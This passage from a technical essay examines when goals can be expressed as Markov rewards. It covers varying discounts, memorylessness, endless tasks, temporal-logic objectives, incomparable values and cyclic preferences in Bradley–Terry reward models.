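Bowling and colleagues interpret Sutton's phrase "cumulative sum" as this sum with varying discounts. The expected return of a policy π over n steps is therefore the utility of the lottery Dₙ(π) that the policy produces, so the reward ranks policies as the goal does in every environment.

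By the theorem, the reward based on the whole history, u(h·t) − u(h), equals r(t) multiplied by all the discounts in h. The past can shrink the rewards for Bob's possible next steps, but it has to shrink them all by the same factor, which we can track with a single running product of the discounts.

The "only if" half holds for Alice's ranking of all lotteries, including comparisons between histories of different lengths, but not always for her ranking of policies. Suppose she gives each history 1 point per walk, plus a bonus equal to the square of its number of steps. Her preferences violate temporal indifference, because each extra step adds a larger bonus than the last. But policies are only compared at the same number of steps, so the bonuses cancel, and a reward of 1 point per walk ranks every policy correctly. Bowling and colleagues overlook goals like this one when they conclude that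 the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when all five conditions do. These exceptions matter little, since Alice could drop the bonus without changing anything she asks of Bob.

### Finding the rewards and discounts

Nobody has to choose a discount in this framework, because Alice's preferences already determine it. Take h = t in the theorem, so that Bob makes the same transition twice. Then

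u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)u(t) = [1 + γ(t)] u(t),

and if u(t) is not zero,

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

If Alice values one walk at 1 and two walks at 1.8, the discount for a walk is 0.8. The discount is 1 if she values two walks at 2, and 0 if the second walk adds nothing.

Bowling and colleagues build an algorithm on this formula. It asks Alice only about very short histories: the empty one, each single transition, and each transition made twice. The algorithm sorts these from worst to best, then finds the gamble between the best and the worst that Alice considers as good as each of the others. It shifts the resulting utilities so that the empty history gets 0, and reads off r(t) = u(t) and the discount. (As published, the search for the break-even gamble can raise a probability from 1 to 3/2 at its first step. Halving the remaining range after each answer, as in the example of Alice's single day,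 avoids the problem.)

Bob's house has two times of day and two jobs, which gives four transitions and so nine histories to ask about, no matter how long Bob works there. The number of comparisons needed to sort them grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. Abel and colleagues' linear program, by contrast, needed a list of policies that could run into the millions.

Some of the questions will be odd. "Walk in the morning" twice in a row describes a day on which morning follows morning, which never happens in the house, though Alice must still say what she thinks of it. The formula also fails for the idle step, which has a utility of 0. Both problems have the same solution, which is to use any history h with a utility other than 0 that can follow t:

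γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)] / u(h).

With a walk as h, the idle step gets (0.9 − 0)/1 = 0.9.

The algorithm assumes that Alice's preferences satisfy the five conditions, without checking. Ignoring the time of day, she gave a single day a utility of 0.2 for either job alone, 0.3 for two walks, 0.2 for vacuuming twice and 1 for one of each. The algorithm would return a reward of 0.2 for each job, with a discount of 0.5 for walking and 0 for vacuuming. A walk followed by vacuuming would then be worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, although Alice gave it 1. The algorithm does not query her about that day, so its output would not reveal the error. Before training Bob, she should compare the predicted utilities of a few mixed histories with the utilities she would assign them.

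### Why "each job once" fails

The wrong prediction is a symptom of a violation that no choice of numbers can cure. If Bob walks the dog in the morning, Alice prefers vacuuming to walking in the evening. If he vacuums in the morning, she prefers walking. Let d be the difference in utility between vacuuming and walking in the evening, considered without any morning before it. Temporal indifference requires

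u(walk, vacuum) − u(walk, walk) = γ(walk) × d,
u(vacuum, vacuum) − u(vacuum, walk) = γ(vacuum) × d.

With Alice's figures, the left-hand sides are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A discount cannot be negative, so d would have to be positive in the first equation and negative in the second, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises with any other figures, as long as she wants the evening's job to differ from the morning's.

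Bowling and colleagues also trace the counterexample to temporal indifference, but they consider only one morning action and claim that no discount fits it. This is not quite enough, because if the morning action is always a walk, d = 1 and γ(walk) = 0.7 satisfy the equation. The contradiction appears when the same d must also work after a morning of vacuuming.

A designer can look for violations of this condition by picking two futures and asking whether anything Bob might do beforehand would reverse her preference between them. If so, no Markov reward can represent her preferences. The hill-walker fails this test because she likes to come down by whichever path she did not take up.

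### A cautious owner who passes

Aversion to risk is a standard objection to the reward hypothesis, and some risk-averse goals do fail. Others pass. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot counts each can as a payment of 1, does not care when it arrives, and values a total of G at

u = 1 − exp(−0.5G).

Each extra can adds less utility than the one before. One can has a utility of 0.393, two have 0.632 and three have 0.777, and no number of cans has a utility above 1. This makes the owner cautious. Suppose the near room always yields three cans, while the far room yields one can half the time and six otherwise. The far room yields more cans on average, 3.5 against 3, but its expected utility is (0.393 + 0.950)/2 = 0.672, which is less than the near room's 0.777, so the owner prefers the near room.

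To see that the goal has a Markov reward, let a payment x come first and a total of G follow. Since exp(−0.5(x + G)) is exp(−0.5x) times exp(−0.5G),

1 − exp(−0.5(x + G)) = [1 − exp(−0.5x)] + exp(−0.5x) [1 − exp(−0.5G)].

The equation has the form r + γu, with a reward of 1 − exp(−0.5x) and a discount of exp(−0.5x). A payment of 1 becomes a reward of 0.393 and a discount of 0.607. A step with no payment has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Three steps with one can each then return

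0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 + 0.607² × 0.393 = 0.777,

as they should.

Each can is like a ticket with a 39.3 per cent chance of winning a prize, where the owner can win only one prize. The second ticket matters only if the first one loses, which happens 60.7 per cent of the time. The discount expresses how much less the owner needs further cans after getting one. It does not reflect impatience, because idle steps carry no penalty and the order of the rewards makes no difference.

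The discount also has to vary, because the preferences can only be represented with a discount of 0.607 for a can and 1 for an empty step.

This works because the owner is equally cautious however many cans the robot already has. Suppose instead that the utility of a total is its square root, a common model of someone who becomes bolder with wealth. Starting from nothing, this owner prefers a sure payment of 1.5 (utility 1.22) to an even chance of 0 or 4 (average utility 1). After a payment of 100, the sure payment gives a utility of √101.5 ≈ 10.07, while the gamble averages (10 + √104)/2 ≈ 10.10. The owner now prefers the gamble, so temporal indifference fails. Among continuous, increasing utilities of a total payment, only straight lines and exponentials never produce such reversals.

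Bowling and colleagues discuss another cautious goal, which is the average return minus a penalty for its variance (how widely the returns are spread). Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. With a penalty of 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero and the score is 1. The best choice therefore depends on the earlier reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal indifference, but this goal also violates independence, because it ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0 but a certain 0 above an even chance of 1 or 0.

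### Related conditions

Economists had used similar conditions long before, such as stationarity, which Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1960 for preferences over streams of consumption. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe it, changing the initial segment of two streams should not affect how they compare. If two pension plans pay the same amount in the first year, a saver with such preferences can choose between them without knowing the amount. Koopmans's streams involved no chance, but according to *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, David Kreps and Evan Porteus later extended his approach to lotteries over time.

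Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness is close to stationarity, but applies to lotteries over trajectories. It requires that

A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B.

(They compare only futures that can follow t, since they work within a given environment.)

Their proof is short. If putting t first never changes a preference, then u(A) and u(t·A), seen as functions of A, are both utility functions for the same ranking. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two such functions can differ only in their zero point and unit. So

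u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A)

for some number r(t) and some positive number m(t). Alice needs two numbers per transition, where the four axioms alone would have required one number per trajectory.

This is almost the equation of the Markov Reward Theorem, but m(t) can be greater than 1. For example, an owner who loves risk might value a total of G at exp(0.5G) − 1. A payment of 1 then becomes a reward of 0.649 with a multiplier of 1.649, so each can makes later cans more important. These preferences are memoryless, and they violate temporal indifference only because Bowling and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an environment with such rewards and multipliers an Affine-Reward MDP, and they suggest studying algorithms for learning in it.

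Given the four axioms, temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if its discount factor may be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for any non-negative factor, but it fails at zero. A factor of 0 makes all futures after t equally good, so t·A ~ t·B even if Alice strictly prefers A to B, which memorylessness rules out. The published proof assumes a positive factor. The gap matters because a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode.

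*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman, closes the gap by adding the condition that each event must either preserve every comparison between futures or make all futures equally good. Events of the second kind are terminal, and the proof shows that they are exactly the ones with a multiplier of zero.

The coffee robot shows what the clause allows. Suppose its owner wants one coffee, minds each walk the robot makes before the coffee arrives, and cares about nothing that happens afterwards. The delivery is then a terminal event, so the walk from the kitchen to the office can have a reward of 0.9 (1 for the coffee minus 0.1 for the walk) and a discount of 0. Position and action are then enough to determine the reward. But if she still minds pointless walking after the coffee arrives, as she did originally, the condition fails, because she prefers a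 round trip through the kitchen to staying put before the first delivery but not after it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give a stricter condition, additivity. Suppose that two lotteries each have a probability p of beginning with the same past, followed by different futures. Under additivity, replacing that past with another one in both lotteries does not change Alice's preference between them, even if the lotteries also differ in what happens with the remaining probability 1 − p. Memorylessness guarantees this only when that remainder is the same in both.

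The difference is enough to force every multiplier to be 1. Let τ be a trajectory that Alice does not consider exactly as good as the empty one. An even chance of τ or ε is as good as an even chance of ε or τ, because it is the same lottery. By additivity, she can put t before τ on one side and before ε on the other:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

In terms of utilities, the indifference means r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. This indifference is also temporal indifference with a factor of 1, and Bowling and colleagues confirm that the two conditions are equivalent given the four axioms.

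Under additivity, a better beginning followed by a better ending always makes a better whole. This can fail under the weaker conditions. Suppose Bob's employer offers him either an advance of 2 points that cuts the value of all later pay to a tenth, or an advance of 1 point that leaves later pay alone. By itself, the advance of 2 is better. But followed by 10 points of later pay, it gives a total of 3, while the advance of 1 followed by 9 points of later pay gives a total of 10.

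| Condition, added to the four axioms | Factor on the future |
|---|---|
| Additivity | 1 for every transition |
| Temporal indifference with a constant factor | One number from 0 to 1 for all transitions |
| Temporal indifference | A number from 0 to 1 for each transition |
| Memorylessness | Any positive number for each transition |
| Memorylessness with the clause for terminal events | Zero or any positive number for each transition |

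Silviu Pitis had already argued in 2019 that the discount factor must be allowed to vary. According to Bowling and colleagues, he holds that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences one might consider rational, and gives three axioms under which a discount that depends on the state and action is rational. Episodic tasks support him, since even a designer who uses a discount of 0.9 at every ordinary step needs a discount of 0 at the end of an episode. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count his additions as two axioms and an assumption, and obtain an equivalent result from memorylessness alone. They also rank finite trajectories instead of his unusual outcomes, which are pairs of a state and a policy.

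### Rationality or convenience

Temporal indifference could be a requirement for any rational person, or a restriction that makes learning easier. Pitis leans towards the first view, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who consider memorylessness a reasonable assumption. Sunk costs offer another argument for this view. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive lets the past influence a choice that can only affect the future, and most people would call that a mistake.

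Many reasonable preferences depend on the past, which is a difficulty for the Markov assumption. A parent with two children and one sweet a day gives the sweet to the child who went without yesterday. A defender of the assumption could reply that the parent cares about a present fact, such as one child's disappointment, which a good description of the state would include. But the parent might care about fairness even if both children had forgotten who got the last sweet. The parent would then need a record of the past to decide who should get the next one.

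Such preferences can still be coherent. The usual sign of incoherence over time is a plan that the planner predictably wants to abandon. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would rather take the $100 at once. Alice, by contrast, wants in the morning for a walk to be followed by vacuuming, and in the evening, after a walk, she still wants vacuuming. Her evening preference depends on what happened in the morning, but she never wants to abandon her earlier plan.

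*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* makes this agreement an axiom called dynamic consistency. If Alice will prefer one continuation to another whatever the next state is, she must already prefer the plan that leads to the first. The axiom permits tastes that change with habit or wealth, and the paper still derives a recursive way to evaluate plans, though the state may have to be the full history.

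In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues describe a related principle, Sequential Consistency, under which Alice's preference between two continuations of a history should be the same whether that history is certain or only one of several possibilities. They find this principle harder to reject than independence, which implies it. Under both principles, her preference can still depend on the history itself. So the four axioms already make Alice as consistent over time as rationality seems to require, and temporal indifference is an additional requirement.

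The condition that makes the reward Markov has a computational benefit. Abel and Ho remark that much of the history of reward has little to do with what rewards can express and more to do with what they make easy to compute. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, the family of methods based on Bellman's equation. Without a condition of this kind, the state an agent needs may grow with every step. Designers can often recover the benefit by adding some memory to the state, which suggests that preferences that violate the condition are not irrational.

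The case for the convenience view is even stronger for the upper limit on the factor. When payments are never negative, the cautious owner satisfies temporal indifference and the risk-loving owner, whose multiplier is 1.649, violates it. If costs replace the payments, the cautious owner's multiplier exceeds 1 instead, so the cautious owner violates the condition and the risk-loving owner satisfies it. A standard of rationality that permits caution about gains but not about losses would be hard to defend. A limit of 1 is still useful when a task has no end, because it stops distant rewards from counting for more than near ones.

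## Tasks that never end

The five conditions concern finite histories, but many tasks have no last step. Alice wants Bob to look after the house indefinitely, so she has to turn a ranking of finite histories into a ranking of policies that run for ever. Bowling and colleagues count π₁ as at least as good as π₂ if Dₙ(π₁) ≿ Dₙ(π₂) from some step N onwards. Likewise, π₁ ranks at least as high as π₂ under a reward if Vₙ(π₁) ≥ Vₙ(π₂) from some step onwards, where Vₙ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the first n rewards.

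### Episodes, discounts and averages

For a task made of episodes, the comparison settles quickly. For example, if a game of chess lasts at most 200 moves and its last move has a discount of 0, Vₙ stops changing by step 200.

With a constant discount below 1, Vₙ approaches the usual infinite sum. If two policies have different sums, the one with the larger sum is ahead from some step onwards. If the sums are equal, the rule may still prefer one. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a policy that earns 10 points immediately and then nothing has the same sum as one that earns 1 point per step for ever. But the second policy's total stays below 10 at every step, so the rule strictly prefers the first.

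With a discount of 1, the totals can grow without limit, so researchers often compare the average reward per step, μ, the limit of Vₙ/n. Suppose the can-collecting robot can stay in a room that yields one can per step, or walk for ten steps to a warehouse that yields two per step. After n steps, for n ≥ 10, the totals are n and 2(n − 10), so the warehouse is ahead from step 21.

If one policy has a higher average reward than another, its total reward is eventually larger and stays larger. Suppose the averages are 2 and 1. Vₙ/n converges to 2 for the better policy and to 1 for the worse one, so eventually the first stays above 1.5 and the second stays below it. From then on, the better policy has the larger total at every step. The same argument works for any two different averages.

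If two averages are equal, the rule's preference can still depend on early rewards. A robot that collects one can per step from the start has a total of n after n steps, and one that starts three steps late has n − 3. Both have an average reward of 1, but the rule prefers the first robot. Bowling and colleagues prove that, in general, when the averages are equal, the rule prefers the larger bias, which is the limit of Vₙ − nμ. Here the biases are 0 and −3. The rule therefore answers what Jonsson calls the standard criticism of average reward in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017), that the average ignores improvements in any finite number of periods.

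### A beacon that leaves two policies unranked

Suppose Bob can switch on a beacon that then flashes forever, lit at one step and dark at the next. Alice gives him 1 point each time it lights up and −1 each time it goes dark, with no discount. If he switches it on at the first step, his running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, and if he waits one step, they are 0, 1, 0, 1, with both patterns repeating forever. The policy with the higher total changes at every step, so there is no N from which either policy's total is always at least as high as the other's, and the rule leaves them unranked.

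Alice's preferences over finite histories are complete, and she can say which policy is ahead after any given number of steps, but she can't rank some policies over a task that never ends. The Markov Reward Theorem still holds, because the reward leaves unranked exactly the policies that her goal leaves unranked. However, Bob can't maximise reward if his only choice is when to start the beacon, because no policy is at least as good as all the others.

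The problem also arises when no reward is negative. In an example that Jonsson adapts from earlier work, one choice yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, …. The first choice's total reward minus the second's alternates between 2 − c and −c, so for any c between 0 and 2 neither choice stays ahead.

The rule can also rank routes in a way that few people would accept. Suppose one route gets the robot to its charger at step 10 for certain, while another gives it an even chance of arriving at each step, and so takes two steps on average. The chance that the robot on the second route has still not arrived by step 40 is about one in a trillion. But that chance is never zero, so from step 10 onwards the rule ranks the slow, certain route higher. If arrival earns 1 point, the other route has the higher discounted reward for every discount below 1. *Reachability and safety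 objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the rule's choice differs both from the choice under all discounts close to 1 and from the choice with the earliest average arrival.

### Other ways to rank endless runs

Jonsson discusses two repairs. One averages the lead over the first n steps and takes the limit as n grows. In his example the limit is 1 − c, so the first choice is better if c is less than 1. The other repair computes discounted sums and lets the discount factor rise towards 1. If there are finitely many states and actions, both repairs select the same policies, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

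Alice can express something close to the first repair without mentioning rewards. She compares lotteries in which the run stops at a random step between 1 and n, instead of histories of exactly n steps. Her ranking already covers such lotteries, and by independence their utilities are the averages of the running totals. For the beacon, these averages are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, … if Bob starts at once and 0, ½, ⅓, ½, … if he waits. The average for starting at once is never lower, so she prefers it. With random stopping, she also prefers the quick route to the charger, because its large early lead outweighs its tiny later deficit.

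No such repair will rank every endless sequence of rewards. Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking of all endless sequences of 0s and 1s that meets two mild conditions: raising the reward at any step makes a sequence better, and swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference. A designer who refuses to favour earlier steps over later ones must therefore leave some sequences unranked or rely on a ranking that nobody can write down.

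Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, studied endless tasks for a decision-maker who ranks outcomes that need not be numerical. He proved that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal, a stationary policy being one that applies the same rule at every step. His approach includes a condition called countable transitivity, which extends transitivity from finite chains of comparisons to infinite ones. (Bowling and colleagues credit the condition to Pitis, who himself credits Sobel.)

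Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids unranked policies by assuming that the designer can directly rank pairs of a state and a policy, each of which stands for an endless process. He also assumes mild impatience, called horizon continuity. If an agent follows a policy π for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of π as n grows, so events in the distant future hardly matter. Given his axioms, Pitis proves that some reward with a fixed discount always values the best policy correctly, although it may misvalue the others.

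His approach requires more of Alice, who has to compare endless processes that begin in different states. Pitis admits that such preferences are hard to observe, because an agent only chooses between processes that start in its current state. Horizon continuity also excludes average reward. If the can robot works in the warehouse for a million steps and then returns to the poorer room for good, its long-run average is 1, not 2, and a longer stay in the warehouse would not change that.

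### Goals about the whole run

Some goals concern the infinite run as a whole. Engineers write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬). The two most important are □, "at every step from now on", and ◇, "now or at some later step". "Never enter the fire" becomes

□¬fire.

"Return to the charger infinitely often" becomes

□◇charger,

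which means that at every step, a visit to the charger is still to come or is happening now. If the robot made only finitely many visits, the formula would fail right after the last one.

A formula is either true or false of an infinite run, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true of the run it produces. A finite history can show that the robot has entered the fire, but not that it never will. It can't show whether the formula about the charger is true or false.

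Avoiding the fire still fits the framework of Bowling and colleagues quite well. Alice can give a reward of −1 and a discount of 0 for entering the fire, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 1 for every other step. Then Vₙ is minus the probability that the robot has entered the fire by step n. A policy with a better chance than another of never entering the fire must eventually have a higher Vₙ.

The charger goal does not fit, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. Suppose the robot can choose at each step whether to be at the charger. A robot that never leaves the charger meets the goal, so it must tie with every other robot that keeps coming back. Any robot that stops coming back must rank lower, so at some step after its last visit Alice must place its history strictly below that of the robot that never leaves. Now suppose a robot stays away until Alice places its history lower,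 visits the charger at the next step, and repeats this forever. It returns infinitely often and should tie for best, but Alice places its history lower at infinitely many steps. So no ranking of finite histories, combined with the eventual-preference rule, can express the goal exactly.

How much this damages the reward hypothesis depends on whether anyone really has such a goal. A robot that visited its charger at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the formula, but its battery would be flat most of the time. Its owner probably wants it to visit at least every hundred steps, and a finite history can show that the robot has broken that rule.

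### Reward, averages and logic compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an objective. They define an objective as a ranking of stationary policies, including stochastic ones. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Their Markov rewards have a constant discount below 1, so their results do not directly apply to the varying discounts of Bowling and colleagues.

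Three of their examples, retold here with the robot, separate Markov reward, average reward (which they call limit-average reward) and temporal logic in every direction:

| Ranking of policies | Markov reward | Limit-average reward | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never risking the fire is best, and all other policies tie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Walking to the charger through the hall beats walking through the kitchen | Yes | No | Yes |
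| Tidying beats idling, and idling beats making a mess | Yes | Yes | No |

In the fire example, a robot stands beside a fire that it can never leave once it steps in. At each step it enters the fire with probability α. If α is 0, the formula □¬fire ("the robot is never in the fire") is certain to be true, so the robot's score is 1. If α is even 0.001, the robot will eventually enter the fire with probability 1, so its score is 0, the same as if it had stepped in immediately. An average reward of 1 per step outside the fire gives the same two scores.

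Under any discounted Markov reward, a tiny change in α changes the value only slightly, so the value cannot jump like this. For example, with 1 point per step outside the fire and a discount of 0.9, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)), which is 9.17 for α = 0.01, 9.91 for α = 0.001 and 10 for α = 0. If all the risky policies have the same value, however small their risk, the safe policy must have that value too.

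The reward fails to match the temporal logic ranking only because that ranking contains ties. Temporal logic ranks a robot that will probably last a thousand steps no higher than one that burns at once. The reward in the example puts the safe policy first and also ranks a small risk above a large one, which most owners would want. So the example proves that Markov rewards cannot reproduce this ranking, but it is a weak reason to prefer temporal logic for keeping robots out of fires.

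In the second case, the robot walks through the hall or the kitchen to the charger and stays at the charger forever. In temporal logic, the formula ◇hall can express a preference for the hall, and a Markov reward can give a point for entering it. Under an average reward, that point adds only 1/n to the average after n steps, which goes to zero as n grows. The point would still count under the eventual-preference rule, even without a discount, so the problem comes from averaging and not from undiscounted reward in general.

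The last ranking needs only one state and three actions. A temporal logic formula is either true or false, so when everything is deterministic it can divide policies into at most two classes. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions give three different values, whether Alice discounts or averages them.

Assigning a number to each whole infinite run and taking the expectation covers all three formalisms, but it is not the most general method. Subramani and colleagues show that it cannot express the aim of making some run happen with a probability of at least one half while being indifferent to any higher probability. The most expressive formalisms in their comparison can express such aims, but they suspect that none of these is tractable to optimise in general. They conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, and advise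 practitioners to choose one to suit the task. They did not study tractability, so this advice rests partly on their suspicion.

### Learning such goals from reward

A learner needs a reward at each step, whereas a temporal formula is true or false of an endless run as a whole. The obvious way to translate □¬fire ("never enter the fire") into rewards is to impose a penalty of 1 for entering the fire and use a constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a fire 500 steps away counts for only 0.0066 of a point. The robot would therefore choose certain destruction in 500 steps over a 1 per cent risk of it now, although the probability of satisfying the formula is 0 for the first option and 0.99 for the second. A higher discount factor limits the problem to more distant fires, but how high it must be depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know.

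Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no robust translation of general LTL goals into discounted reward preserves optimal policies, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) recounts. "Robust" means roughly that small errors in the transition probabilities do little harm. Alur and colleagues left open whether average reward would do better.

If a robot's goal is to return to its charger infinitely often, maximising its average reward per step can favour the wrong policy. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. A policy that visits the charger every hundred steps is certain to meet the goal, but its average reward is only 0.01. A policy with an even chance of staying at the charger forever or never returning has an expected average of 0.5, but meets the goal with probability ½.

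*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that every LTL goal can be written as an average reward that preserves optimal policies, if the reward is given a finite memory. The same is true of ω-regular goals, a larger class that includes "be at the charger at every even-numbered step". The paper also shows how to learn these policies by approximately solving a series of discounted problems.

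This supports the reward hypothesis on the looser reading, where the reward only has to rank the best policies highest. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound how long the learner will need. The fire example suggests why such a bound would be hard to give. After any finite amount of experience, an action that has always been safe might still carry a one-in-a-million risk, and over an endless run that risk would lower the score from 1 to 0.

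The 2024 method also assumes that the learner can restart its task. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* proposes an algorithm that learns from average reward without relying on episodes. It covers a narrower class called absolute liveness goals. A run that meets such a goal still meets it after any finite sequence of steps is added to its start. Returning to the charger infinitely often is an absolute liveness goal, but never entering the fire is not, because the added steps might include entering the fire.

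## Goals that break the expected-utility axioms

Some goals about finite histories also cannot be represented by any reward. If a goal breaks only temporal indifference, a reward that depends on the whole history can still represent it. But if a goal breaks one of the four expected-utility axioms, no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce its ranking of lotteries. A reward may still pick out the best policy for that goal in a particular environment.

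### Incomparable values

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to question completeness. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang points out that one thing is greater than another only in some respect, so a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball but not simply "greater".

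Suppose a town council has to choose between two bus timetables. Timetable A scores 10 for residents' happiness and 4 for fairness between villages, while timetable B scores 4 for happiness and 10 for fairness. The councillors can't say which is better, but they aren't indifferent either. If they were, any small improvement to A would make them prefer it to B. Yet when A's happiness score rises to 10.1, they still can't say which is better.

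No reward can reproduce this pattern. If A and B have the same utility, the improved A must rank above B, and if their utilities differ, one of the original timetables already ranks above the other.

A set of rewards can reproduce it. Let w be the weight on happiness and 1 − w the weight on fairness. Suppose the councillors accept any w from 0.3 to 0.7 and call one timetable better only if it scores higher under all of these weights. A scores 4 + 6w and B scores 10 − 6w, so A is ahead when w is above 0.5 and behind when it is below, and neither is better. The improved A scores 4 + 6.1w, which is still behind B at w = 0.3 (5.83 against 8.2). Robert Aumann developed a version of expected-utility theory without completeness in 1962, which Abel et al. and Bowling et al. both cite.

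The best reply is that the buses have to run to some timetable. A reward with w = 0.5 agrees with every comparison the councillors make, and also ranks the timetables they don't compare. This would count as a success by the standard in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which requires a reward to agree only with the comparisons the designer made. On the strict reading of Bowling and colleagues it is a failure, because the reward ranks timetables that the goal leaves unranked.

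The looser standard seems right for a designer. A fixed weight also protects the councillors from a mistake. Without one, they might let an agent swap the improved A for B and then B for the original A, since neither swap makes things worse by their own standards, and end up with a clearly worse timetable than they started with. An agent that maximises the score at w = 0.5 can't do this, because each swap must raise the same score. But the weight of 0.5 is a judgement the councillors never made, and the agent will act on it in every close case.

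### Preferences that run in a circle

If Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Few people would defend such a goal once they noticed the cycle, but groups of sensible people can easily have cyclic preferences. Suppose one person ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

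Developers of language models meet the problem when they train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on pairwise judgements from many people. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats another equals the difference between their rewards. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers in a circle, where each beats the next with probability 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1 each time, so the log odds around the circle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Reward differences around a circle always add up to zero, so no rewards fit all three comparisons. By symmetry, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts an even split for every pair, which loses about 0.08 bits of information per comparison.

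In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) states the general rule that a scalar reward fits a set of log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If they do, one can set the reward of one answer to 0 and find the others by adding log odds along any path, since all paths give the same result.

This condition is stricter than transitivity. In an example by Xing, one evaluator has consistent values, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but notices some differences more easily than others. With moderate settings, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, A beats C 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. Every majority is correct and the preferences don't form a cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B above A, because it ranks answers by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. Out of 200 comparisons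 each, B wins about 128 and A wins 120.

Dong and colleagues add that the problem depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes answers. They split the model's excess loss into two parts, one from treating different answers as the same and the other from disagreements that no scalar can fit. In the circle of three, suppose the model can't tell A from C. On average, B then wins as often as it loses against the merged pair, so the comparison no longer shows a circle, and all of the 0.08 bits count as loss from treating different answers as the same. If the model distinguishes all three answers, all of the loss counts as disagreement.

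In experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences among jokes and kinds of sushi, Dong and colleagues found that finer representations reduced the loss from missing detail but increased the loss from disagreement. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level. A reward model with finer features can give them no weight, so the best possible reward would not get worse as detail was added. The minimum must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. More detail still can't remove a circle of preferences.

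Circular preferences may have only a small effect in real data. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 32 models and 74 pairs. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. In votes simulated from the best-fitting scalar score, it averaged 2.5 per cent and reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than one in a hundred simulations. A single score therefore doesn't fit these votes exactly, but it loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, about a twenty-fourth of the loss in the circle of three. The evidence for a cyclic part was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Since the votes come from many people and many prompts, the cyclic part could reflect disagreement between voters, limited attention or both.

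In reply to evidence of this kind, Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the work of Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others on how people depart from the rational model, but distinguish having a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Xing's evaluator illustrates the distinction, because the evaluator's values are consistent even though the recorded choices fit no reward. Each voter in Condorcet's paradox also has a consistent ranking, but the group has no ranking of its own until it adopts a rule for combining the voters' rankings.

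The reply succeeds in showing that inconsistent choices don't prove that goals are inconsistent, but it also means that we can't infer consistent goals from consistent choices. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. The circular choices are therefore a bigger problem for fitting one reward to many people than for Sutton's claim about goals.

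A group could insist on deciding every pair by majority vote. In the circle, each answer loses to another, so none is best. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time does better, because it wins half its comparisons against any of the three. Some researchers working on language models have recently looked for randomised policies of this kind instead of maximising a scalar reward.

### A constraint on an average

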